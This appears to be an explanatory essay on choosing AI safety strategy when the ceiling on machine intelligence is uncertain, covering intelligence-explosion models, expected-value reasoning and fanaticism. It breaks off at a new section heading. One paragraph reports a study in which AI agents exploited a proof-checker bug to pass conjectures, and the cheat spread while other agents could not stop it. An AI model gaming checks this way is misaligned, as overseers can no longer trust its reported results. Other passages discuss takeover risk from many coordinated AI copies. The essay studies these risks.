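# Choosing AI safety strategy when nobody knows how high machine intelligence can go

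## What an intelligence ceiling is and how uncertain it is

An intelligence ceiling is the level beyond which AI systems cannot improve, or beyond which improvement no longer gives them more power to affect the world. Nobody knows where it lies. AI may level off not far above human ability, or it may go far beyond it. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, need different plans for the two cases. Audits, courts, security teams and rival AI systems can probably contain a machine somewhat cleverer than the people watching it, but they may be useless against one that outclasses all of them together. Sotala likewise says in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that AI able to take control of the world before any human reacts calls for a very different approach from AI that develops over decades and never gets far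 past the human level.

Governments and companies are already deciding how fast to build AI and what to protect first, but they may not have conclusive evidence of how high the ceiling is until systems close to it exist.

### Ability, effect and resources

People who argue about the ceiling often have different limits in mind. One is a limit on cognitive ability, meaning how well any system could learn and reason. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, takes as the endpoint an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average across all computable environments, weighted with the same preference for simple ones. No computer can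 run AIXI, but programs can approximate it from below and improve as they get more computing power. The scale leading up to AIXI is continuous, with no natural stopping point at the human level. However, AIXI is a poor guide to what anyone can build, because brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for each modest gain.

Separately, the world may limit how much extra intelligence can achieve past some point. Small errors in a weather model grow as it runs forward, and Sotala explains that many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, adds that possible actions, pieces of evidence and explanations multiply faster than any reasoner can work through them. Drug trials and economic policies also take time to produce results, however clever their designer. Sotala points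 out that none of this means humans are near the limit. Pilditch likewise distinguishes the best possible reasoning about the future, which faces hard ceilings, from reasoning that is merely better than ours. He thinks the latter is "eminently feasible", although he found no positive evidence of it in the language models of the time.

Available resources also limit intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several such limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chips. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down. Even perfect chips and algorithms would be limited by the resources of the solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. A new kind of chip or algorithm can shift some of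 these limits, but not the limits set by logic and physics.

Mixing these up produces bad arguments. Even if chaos defeats long-range forecasting, AI may keep improving at breaking into computers. And even if AIXI is far above us, a data centre may not be able to get anywhere near it. Impossibility theorems also help less than one might hope. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess, but as Genewein and colleagues note, this hardly matters, because good approximations play superbly with a tiny fraction of the computation. The ceiling that matters for strategy is the limit AI would reach first during the period one is planning for.

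### Low-ceiling and high-ceiling worlds

For safety, the useful quantity is the capability margin, meaning how far an AI system exceeds whatever could oppose it, whether people, institutions or rival AI systems. The usual yardstick, "human level", is a bad one for safety because humanity's defense depends on states, companies, armies and laboratories with tools, not on any single person. In a low-ceiling world, human institutions using tools and weaker AI can check and resist even the best possible AI. In a high-ceiling world, AI can come to outmatch all of humanity's institutions together.

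This is a higher bar than most definitions of superintelligence set. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind illustrate their definition with a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to 2010 technology, since otherwise people could match any superintelligence by first building one. The comparison group is about the size of a research field or a large corporation. Humanity as a whole is much larger, controls the power stations, and has its own AI. A system could therefore meet the DeepMind definition even in a low-ceiling world.

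Ceilings can also differ by domain, and AI can progress much further in one domain than in others. As of late 2026, it has already surpassed the best human mathematicians. Genewein and colleagues cite several of the year's results, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside push, can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. OpenAI's systems generated hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch. Specialists had not solved these problems, so a ceiling at the level of the best human mathematician is no longer plausible.

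Yet mathematics is also where people can most easily check a machine's work. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so even though machines have a large lead in ability, mathematicians can be sure that a proof holds when they could never have found it themselves. Automatic checking may also explain the speed of progress. Ord observes that much of this progress has relied on training models against answers that a machine can mark automatically, and performance may plateau where no such marking exists. The domains that matter most for safety, such as computer security, weapons, persuasion and the running of large organisations, vary a great deal in how well answers can be marked automatically. A very high ceiling in one of them could be enough to do great harm.

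### A model of how far software could run

The best-known attempt to estimate how fast and how far AI could improve is Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They start when an AI company can hand all of its AI research to AI. For concreteness, they assume that 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. They then hold computing power fixed and model only improvements in software, which includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning and everything else that gets more out of the same chips. They define one doubling of software as any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

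The loop is simple. Better software supplies more AI labour, and more labour improves software faster. Against this, improvements get harder to find, researchers working side by side duplicate each other's efforts, and experiments compete for a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden gather these effects into a number $r$, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the current doubling takes time $T$, the next one takes

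$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\,(1/r \,-\, 1)}$$

where $p$ captures how much extra parallel labour helps. (At their middle value of 0.3, doubling the labour force overnight speeds up progress by about 23%.) When $r$ is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With $p$ at 0.3 and $r$ at 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3% less time; with $r$ at 0.6, it takes about 15% more.

If $r$ stayed above 1 forever, software would reach infinity in finite time. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by picking a distance to the "effective limits" of software, counting the doublings in it, and subtracting the same amount from $r$ at every doubling, so that $r$ hits zero exactly at the ceiling. The ceiling therefore affects progress long before software reaches it. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows over the remaining five-sixths. If $r$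 starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for more than 70% of the doublings.

They then draw values for four inputs at random, many times over, and run the loop for each draw.

| Input | Range (middle value) | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times (8) | Small surveys of AI researchers, estimates of particular gains, a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | Measured efficiency gains in computer vision, then five adjustments |
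| Value of parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | Assumptions about duplicated effort and the need for experiments |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (11) | A list of conceivable gains with a rough size for each |

In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. These are years at the recent overall pace, which multiplied effective compute (computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) by roughly ten per year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. The paper rules out thirty years of progress in one year without a major paradigm change.

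Their estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is the sum of two ranges. The first is the gap in learning efficiency between early AI and the human brain, which uses an estimated $10^{24}$ computing operations in a lifetime of learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to take over AI research uses $10^{28}$, which makes it four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and they widen this to a range of two to six. The second range is how much more efficient than a brain a learner could be. By the rules of thumb for training language models, the brain sees far too little data for its size, and correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and escaping the brain's physical constraints might add a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplied together with a few smaller items, these gains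 come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They found the top of that range extreme and suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10.

Most of this is guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, and they consider the distance to the ceiling the most uncertain part. Their estimate of the returns to research starts from a measurement that efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. But their adjustments raise that figure to 4 and then lower it to 1.2, and the last adjustment assumes that the ceiling is about ten orders of magnitude away, so the guess about the ceiling enters the model twice. They also assume that $r$ falls steadily, which they say could easily be very wrong in either direction.

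These percentages estimate how fast AI might improve if the ceiling is far away, but they aren't evidence that it is, because the range starts at six orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden borrow an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt that a gain of that size, a million-fold, could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million, each faster and considerably more capable than any human expert. The model excludes a paradigm that stalls soon after AI takes over AI research, and they acknowledge that this makes them understate the extremes at both ends.

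### What could slow the climb, and why it would end

Genewein and colleagues consider several possible obstacles. High-quality training data may run out. The supply of money, chips and energy may not keep growing fast enough, or neural networks may prove to be the wrong foundation. Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries are used up: keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They doubt that this last obstacle is decisive. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year, though those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

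Two of the obstacles are less familiar. The "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on an equally vast body of text, but with only the science from before Newton, could have reasoned its way to general relativity. The "evaluation problem" is that developers need to score a system in order to improve it, and nobody knows how to score general ability once it exceeds our own. They also list deliberate slowdown through regulation or public backlash. They name something that might overcome each obstacle, and leave the balance between the two as an open research question. However, they think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, at least for AI systems working in groups.

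Explosive growth would level off regardless of these obstacles, and Ord gives the clearest account of why. In many growth models, AI ability reaches infinity by a fixed date. These models treat the feedback as continuous, but in practice each trip round the loop (design a better system, build it, set it to work) takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without bound. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

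Real self-improvement loops have a minimum generation time, which is the time needed to produce each improved system. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and better pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. Ord therefore expects growth to start as an exponential at human speed, steepen while machines take over the work and the generation time falls, and settle into a faster exponential once that time stops falling. Growth eventually flattens as room for improvement runs out. This could happen many orders of magnitude up, or quite early because of some weakness in the system that began the process. Even without an infinite spike, change could be very fast. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the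 curve, a decade's progress would arrive every year.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

All of this assumes that more ability means more power. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the most developed case for a low practical ceiling. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that what matters for safety is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power much more to technology than to their brains. They point out that our biology has barely changed since prehistory, yet we are already superintelligent by prehistoric standards. They see AI as another tool that adds to human power, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. On that comparison, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent.

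They support this by arguing that humans are limited mainly by speed, which matters in chess and in controlling a nuclear reactor, where engineers already build narrow automatic tools and keep people in charge of the whole system. In many other activities, including forecasting and persuasion, they expect people to be close to the limit set by chance. Learning can also be slow in the real world. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself in hours, but self-driving cars took two decades because every round of learning had to be safe on real roads. If they are right, ordinary safeguards such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-outs can provide most of the control needed. They favour a policy of resilience.

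The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. To the complaint that intelligence has no single scale, the group answers with a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size can be measured by height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. The group agrees that chance limits forecasting and persuasion but sees no reason to put the limit at the current human level, since record holders keep losing their records to people with more talent or better methods. It compares treating the current best as the limit to watching the fastest sprinter and concluding that nothing in the universe can move faster. The group also argues that much of the delay in teaching AI to drive on real roads must come from how inefficiently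 today's AI learns, because teenagers learn to drive in months.

The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about ability. Evolution had no reason to stop at the highest possible intelligence, and the mathematical results of 2026 would be very surprising if it had. The argument about tools is harder to dismiss. A very able machine gains no lead over people who have an equally good one, provided that they add something to it and that it works for them. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people add almost nothing in chess, where the human in a human-machine team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. It is unclear how many other activities will become like chess. And if the assistants are copies of the system that people are trying to restrain, it makes little sense to count them on the human side, so the definition of a low-ceiling world credits institutions only with weaker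 AI. It is still an open question how much power extra ability gives, and how soon, in places where experiments are slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

### Deep uncertainty

The intelligence ceiling is deeply uncertain. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the right model, the probabilities and how to value the outcomes, and all three are in question for the ceiling. This is harder to manage than the uncertainty an insurer faces, since the insurer does not know which houses will burn down but has good statistics on how many will.

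The first problem with models is deciding what to measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, and that the underlying measure, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, has grown exponentially. Nobody has shown which scale is the natural one for intelligence in general. Even with an agreed scale, the early part of a curve that will soon flatten looks much like the early part of one that will not. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out that an intelligence explosion is under way.

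Researchers also disagree about how likely each outcome is. Davidson and Houlden expect a software explosion to run for at least several orders of magnitude, and they cite Erdil and Barnett as doubting that it would last beyond one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome but decline to attach numbers to it. There is no record of past intelligence explosions to check any of these views against. People disagree about values as well. Genewein and colleagues report that some researchers and policymakers want to cap the rate of progress to keep societies stable, while others consider the delay to medicine, climate science and economic growth a serious harm in itself. More research would narrow some of these gaps, but planners today have no established odds to base their calculations on.

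### Danger from numbers alone

A low ceiling does not make us safe, because AI systems can be copied. Training a human expert takes decades, but a developer with spare chips can start another copy of an AI with all the skill and memory of the original. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade held for another ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, enough in principle to run, for each instance running today, more instances than there are people. Copies can also pass information to one another far faster than people can talk. So even if no single system ever got past the human level, very large groups of them might, as a corporation can do things no single employee could.

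The DeepMind report treats this as a route to greater capability and does not discuss it as a threat, but it could easily become one. Human institutions also consist of human-level members, and fairly small groups of people have overthrown governments. Even Davidson and Houlden's starting point, 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed, amounts to the labour of 900,000 experts who never sleep. A workforce of that size or many times larger could threaten humanity if its members shared goals that conflicted with ours, or if one person commanded them all. With enough copies, the world might not even remain a low-ceiling one, despite the limit on each individual mind. Even institutions capable of resisting such a workforce would have to notice the threat in time and have their defences ready.

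Genewein and colleagues describe a small example of how this can go, a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to sanction the cheats or get the experimenters to step in. The researchers who ran the study believe the group could have contained the cheating if it had had such means.

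## Whether a small chance of a very high ceiling should decide everything

AI could do great harm even under a low ceiling, but many people who work on AI safety still plan mainly for a high one. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. High-ceiling worlds hold most of the risk and most of the value at stake. An AI that outmatches all human institutions could kill everyone or take control for good, and one that worked for us could do more good than any earlier invention.
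2. The probability of a high ceiling is not negligible.
3. People should choose the option with the highest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
4. So people should plan for the high-ceiling world, even if they think a low ceiling is much more likely.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps. They show that a high ceiling would matter a great deal, but a planner also needs to know how much preparing for it would change the outcome.

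### The missing term

Suppose a planner can spend a budget on preparing for one world or the other. The expected gain is the product of three numbers: the credence $p$ that this world is the actual one, the change $\Delta$ that the budget makes to the chance of success there, and the stakes $S$, meaning the difference in value between success and failure. Preparing for the high-ceiling world (H) beats preparing for the low-ceiling world (L) if

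$$p_H \, \Delta_H \, S_H \;>\; p_L \, \Delta_L \, S_L$$

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 1% chance that the ceiling is high, and that the stakes would then be 1,000 times larger. Spending the budget on the low-ceiling world would raise the chance of success there by 5 percentage points. If we count the low-ceiling stakes as 1, that work is worth 0.99 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.0495. Work on the high-ceiling world is worth 0.01 × 1,000 × $\Delta_H$, or 10 $\Delta_H$, where $\Delta_H$ is the increase in the chance of success there. It is worth more than the low-ceiling work only if $\Delta_H$ is above about 0.5 percentage points. If $\Delta_H$ is 0.1 points, it is worth 0.01, about a fifth as much.

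The threshold depends heavily on the planner's other numbers. This table holds the 5 points in the low-ceiling world fixed and shows the increase in success that effort must produce in the high-ceiling world to break even.

| Credence in a high ceiling | Stakes 10 times larger | Stakes 100 times larger | Stakes 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 4.5 points | 0.45 points | 0.045 points |
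| 30% | 1.2 points | 0.12 points | 0.012 points |

Effort might achieve very little in a high-ceiling world, since an AI able to outmatch every institution could probably get past most safeguards too. But if a planner is unsure how little, the choice of estimate matters. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, points out that when uncertainty about the stakes spans several orders of magnitude, the average lies well above the middle estimate. The same is true of $\Delta_H$. Suppose the planner thinks effort is equally likely to move success by 1 point or by 0.01 points. The middle of that range, in orders of magnitude, is 0.1 points, a fifth of what effort in that world needs to come out ahead, but the average is 0.505 points, which is just enough.

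### The same argument about climate change

Economists have had a very similar dispute about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, first estimated the chance of extreme warming by pooling 22 studies of how far temperatures rise when carbon dioxide doubles and adding a rough allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated that if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but he thought it would be worse to treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero.

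Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is about fat tails. A distribution has a fat tail, in his sense, if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The bell curve has thin tails. But an analyst who knows a process only from past observations doesn't know exactly how widely its outcomes spread, because extreme outcomes have rarely or never happened. Once the analyst allows for the possibility that the true spread is larger than it looks, the tail becomes fat.

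Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about risk aversion, under which an extra unit of consumption becomes ever more valuable as people approach having nothing. As outcomes in the tail get worse, that value rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected benefit of setting a little aside for the future is infinite. That would justify giving up almost anything today. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to cap how bad the worst outcome can be, in effect by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends mainly on the cap, and no finite amount of data removes that dependence.

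Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the tail can matter a great deal without producing infinities. His example is a building code that sets how far houses must stand from an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might give a distance of 100 metres. If planning for ever rarer earthquakes changes the distance for a while and it then settles, the problem has weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing (200 metres, 400, 1,000) and never settles, the problem has strong tail dominance, which is the only kind the dismal theorem describes, and there is no best policy.

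Nordhaus argued that strong tail dominance needs unusual assumptions. People must treat near-zero consumption as infinitely bad, and then they should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit. No society behaves like that. The tail must also be very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. In his simplified version, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite if

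$$\alpha < k + 1$$

where $\alpha$ measures risk aversion and $k$ measures how quickly the probability of an economic collapse falls as the collapse gets deeper. He estimated $k$ from ten-year declines in output across 188 countries since 1950. His estimates varied with the sample, but at a value of 3 the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. He also used an ice-core record covering 400,000 years to argue for an upper limit of around 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide.

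Some of this reply carries over to AI. Human extinction would be terrible, but if we treat it as finitely bad, expected values exist and a planner can compare them as above. However, Nordhaus's evidence for limits has no counterpart in AI, because we have no historical record of machine intelligence comparable to the climate record in ice cores. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, though he felt climate change was the most serious. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit us, and less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. By that standard, AI far above human ability belongs with climate change, since nobody has seen it and we know of no firm limit on how far it could go.

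The most useful point for AI strategy is Nordhaus's observation that the dismal theorem concerns how bad the future might be and includes no policies to choose between. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the tail risk they pose is irrelevant to the choice of policy, however large the expected loss. In the terms used above, $\Delta_H$ is zero, so multiplying it by large stakes still gives zero. Weitzman himself warned that remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering have bad tails of their own. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas behind his approach than about its technical details.

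### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Other critics object to relying on expected value at all. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to create a huge number of happy lives in return. You are almost certain he is lying. But however small a chance you give that he is honest, he can promise enough lives that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, and the critics suspect that arguments about superintelligence go wrong in the same way.

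In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however small, is better than a modest good for certain. *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* illustrates it with a potion that almost certainly kills you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. On average the potion gives you a thousand years of happy life, so a fanatic who cares about years of happy life would drink it.

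Fanaticism is hard to reject. Suppose someone offers to make your prize ten times larger if you accept a slightly lower chance of winning it, 99.9% of what it was. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 20,000 such trades, your chance of winning is about two in a billion. If each trade is an improvement and improvements add up, you should prefer this long shot to the original sure prize. Beckstead and Thomas (2024) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that there are three ways to respond, all uncomfortable. You can be reckless and accept the long shot, be timid and refuse one of the trades even though the prize could be vastly larger, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

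*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. One of its objections to the alternatives concerns a timid planner who thinks extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it. This planner needs to know how much value the past contained, so a discovery about how happy the ancient Egyptians were could change which charity deserves money today. This seems absurd, because nothing we do now can affect them.

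Bradley Monton defended a simpler solution in 2019, ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who discussed the idea in a 1714 letter. But it is hard to decide what counts as one outcome. In a lottery with a billion tickets, each ticket is very unlikely to win, but one of them will, so nobody should ignore all the possible results. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that discounters need a procedure for telling when neglecting outcomes is harmless, and that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts.

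Tarsney takes a middle position, on which reasonable people may give tiny probabilities more or less weight, within limits. But he argues that these differences often won't affect which option they should choose. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Nearly everyone agrees that we shouldn't choose a dominated option. The world also contains a lot of value that our choices don't affect, including the lives of past people and animals, and we are very unsure how much. When we add this uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often dominates the other. As a rough rule, a small chance of a huge benefit dominates a sure benefit once its probability exceeds the size of the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. If the sure benefit is one life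 and the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a billion. The result assumes that the value of a world is the sum of the value in each life.

### A high ceiling is not a long shot

Little of this dispute applies to a high ceiling, because many researchers put its probability in the tens of percent. The DeepMind report, for instance, considers a plateau near human level unlikely. Some of the remaining probability belongs to worlds where AI passes that level but the ceiling is still low. Even so, preparing for a high ceiling with a probability of 20% doesn't require fanaticism.

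Even a 1% chance would be large enough that acting on it wouldn't be a case of Pascal's mugging, just as buying fire insurance isn't. Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that climate scientists use "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5%. By that definition, most of the risks we insure against are extremely unlikely, including car crashes and premature death in any given year.

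Small probabilities can also enter through $\Delta_H$. One researcher's career might lower the risk of catastrophe by only a millionth of a percentage point, even if the catastrophe is quite likely. As a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains, real choices usually shift a moderate probability by a small amount, for example from 20% to 19.99%. Neither figure is small enough to ignore, so a rule that ignores only tiny probabilities gives no reason to ignore the difference between them. Anyone who dismisses the researcher's work because it changes the odds so little would also have to dismiss voting in most elections. Governments and large companies hardly face this problem, because they can change the odds by much more.

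The worry about fanaticism is a weak objection to planning for a high ceiling. People usually suspect Pascal's mugging when someone has invented an enormous number to offset a negligible probability. A planner with 30% credence in a high ceiling doesn't need one. If the stakes are only ten times larger in the high-ceiling world, effort there has to raise the chance of success by 1.2 points, much less than the same budget achieves in the low-ceiling world.

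### How large the stakes are

Figures like "1,000 times larger" usually come largely from counting the people who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be $10^{16}$ future lives. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

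David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that surviving this century doesn't guarantee the centuries after it. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model in which each century is worth $v$ and carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ lowers the chance of extinction this century by $fr$. Getting through the century is worth $v/r$, counting the century itself and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives $fv$, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century. Higher risk gives us more to prevent but leaves less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

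The stakes become very large only if the danger is temporary. Thorstad works through a case in which risk stays at 20% per century before falling to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 of a century if it lasts twenty. He doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk so quickly, but he sets aside the argument that AI might, for example by enabling a single well-run authority to manage the other risks.

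That omission matters here because the argument has the best chance of being right when the ceiling is high. Suppose risk stays at 20% per century in a low-ceiling world, so surviving this century is worth five centuries, while success in a high-ceiling world cuts risk to 0.1%, so survival is worth a thousand. The stakes are then 200 times larger under the high ceiling, and at 1% credence, effort there has to raise the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points to match effort in the low-ceiling world. But if success in the high-ceiling world leaves risk at 20%, and its centuries are no better than ours, the stakes are equal. At 1% credence, effort there is then worth less than effort in the low-ceiling world, even if it guarantees success. People who assume enormous stakes are assuming that advanced AI would make the future much safer or much better, and they should explain why they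 expect that.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) adds that familiar estimates depend on an unstated assumption that humanity will be very safe. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to average about two in a million. The paper also re-examines an estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. In one version of the model, the programme cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000, because something else would probably kill the people the programme had saved.

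*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the stakes stay small only if lasting safety is nearly impossible, because even a modest chance of it makes the average future very long. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. The reply is reasonable if the chance of lasting safety really is modest, say one in twenty. But if the chance is one in a billion, and the planner makes up the difference by imagining a larger future, the argument does depend on fanaticism.

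### What delay would cost

A high ceiling also makes the good outcomes better, which complicates the case for caution. If AI could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, each year of delay would leave many people sick or poor for longer than necessary. Some people worry that even assuming a limit could mean losing some of these benefits. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, interviewed about limits to machine intelligence for *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), said he did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become.

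Suppose the good future is worth the same amount every year. Delaying it by one year loses one year of that value, but if the delay also lowers the chance of catastrophe by $\delta$, it gains $\delta$ times the future's expected length in years. The delay is worthwhile if $\delta$ is greater than one divided by that length. With Thorstad's 20% risk per century, the future lasts about 500 years on average, so a year's delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. At 0.1% per century, the future lasts about 100,000 years and the threshold is 0.001 points. For someone who counts only the next 50 years, the threshold is 2 points.

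The value of each year cancels out of this calculation because it multiplies both the loss and the gain. So a higher ceiling is not in itself a reason for or against delay. It matters through its effect on the size of the risk, how much a delay would reduce that risk, and how long the future would last. The calculation assumes that the delay ends, and it is a little unfair to people alive now, because those who die during the delay lose far more than one year.

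### The precautionary argument

Some people reach the same conclusion without calculating anything. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI development, include a "Capability Caution" principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI because there is no consensus. Conn takes this to mean it is safer to assume there are no limits. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the researchers she interviewed, compares AI safety with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. He thinks we should assume AI will become as capable as possible, and says that "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape".

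The wording of the principle doesn't support this, because declining to assume a low ceiling is different from assuming a high one. The comparison with cryptography is also weaker than it looks. A cipher that resists a very powerful attacker will also resist a weak one, and the added strength usually takes few extra resources. But AI safety has limited money and people, and some measures designed for a high ceiling may be useless or even harmful under a low one. Daniel Weld, another of the researchers, feared that talk of superhuman AI would distract from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI. If he is right, preparing for a high ceiling would leave us less ready for those problems if the ceiling turned out to be low.

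The precautionary principle in law and policy has a different problem. Roughly, it forbids policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that whether it forbids something depends on how many choices one considers together. Suppose a regulator rejects anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI system adds a risk of 0.1%. Every system passes, but the chance that at least one of a hundred systems causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%, so the regulator should have rejected the whole series. Vredenburgh points out that the principle gives no basis for choosing between these ways of counting. Regulators who consider one system at a time may even have to approve each one, since the benefits are significant and the added risk is very small. She expects politicians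 to consider systems this way because they think in the short term, as they have with climate change.

Expected value handles this case better because it has no threshold. It counts each system's 0.1% risk, which is already too much if the stakes are high enough. But it needs a probability for each system, and under deep uncertainty regulators may not have one they can defend. Some decision rules avoid probabilities, but a rule based only on the worst outcome raises Weitzman's worry that precaution, taken too literally, would freeze all progress.

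## Aiming effort at the worlds where it changes the outcome

Leverage is how much a unit of effort would change the outcome if a particular world were the actual one. It may be lowest in the most dangerous world, so danger alone is not enough reason to focus there. Effort achieves little if almost nothing can prevent a disaster, or if almost nothing could cause one.

### The logistic success curve

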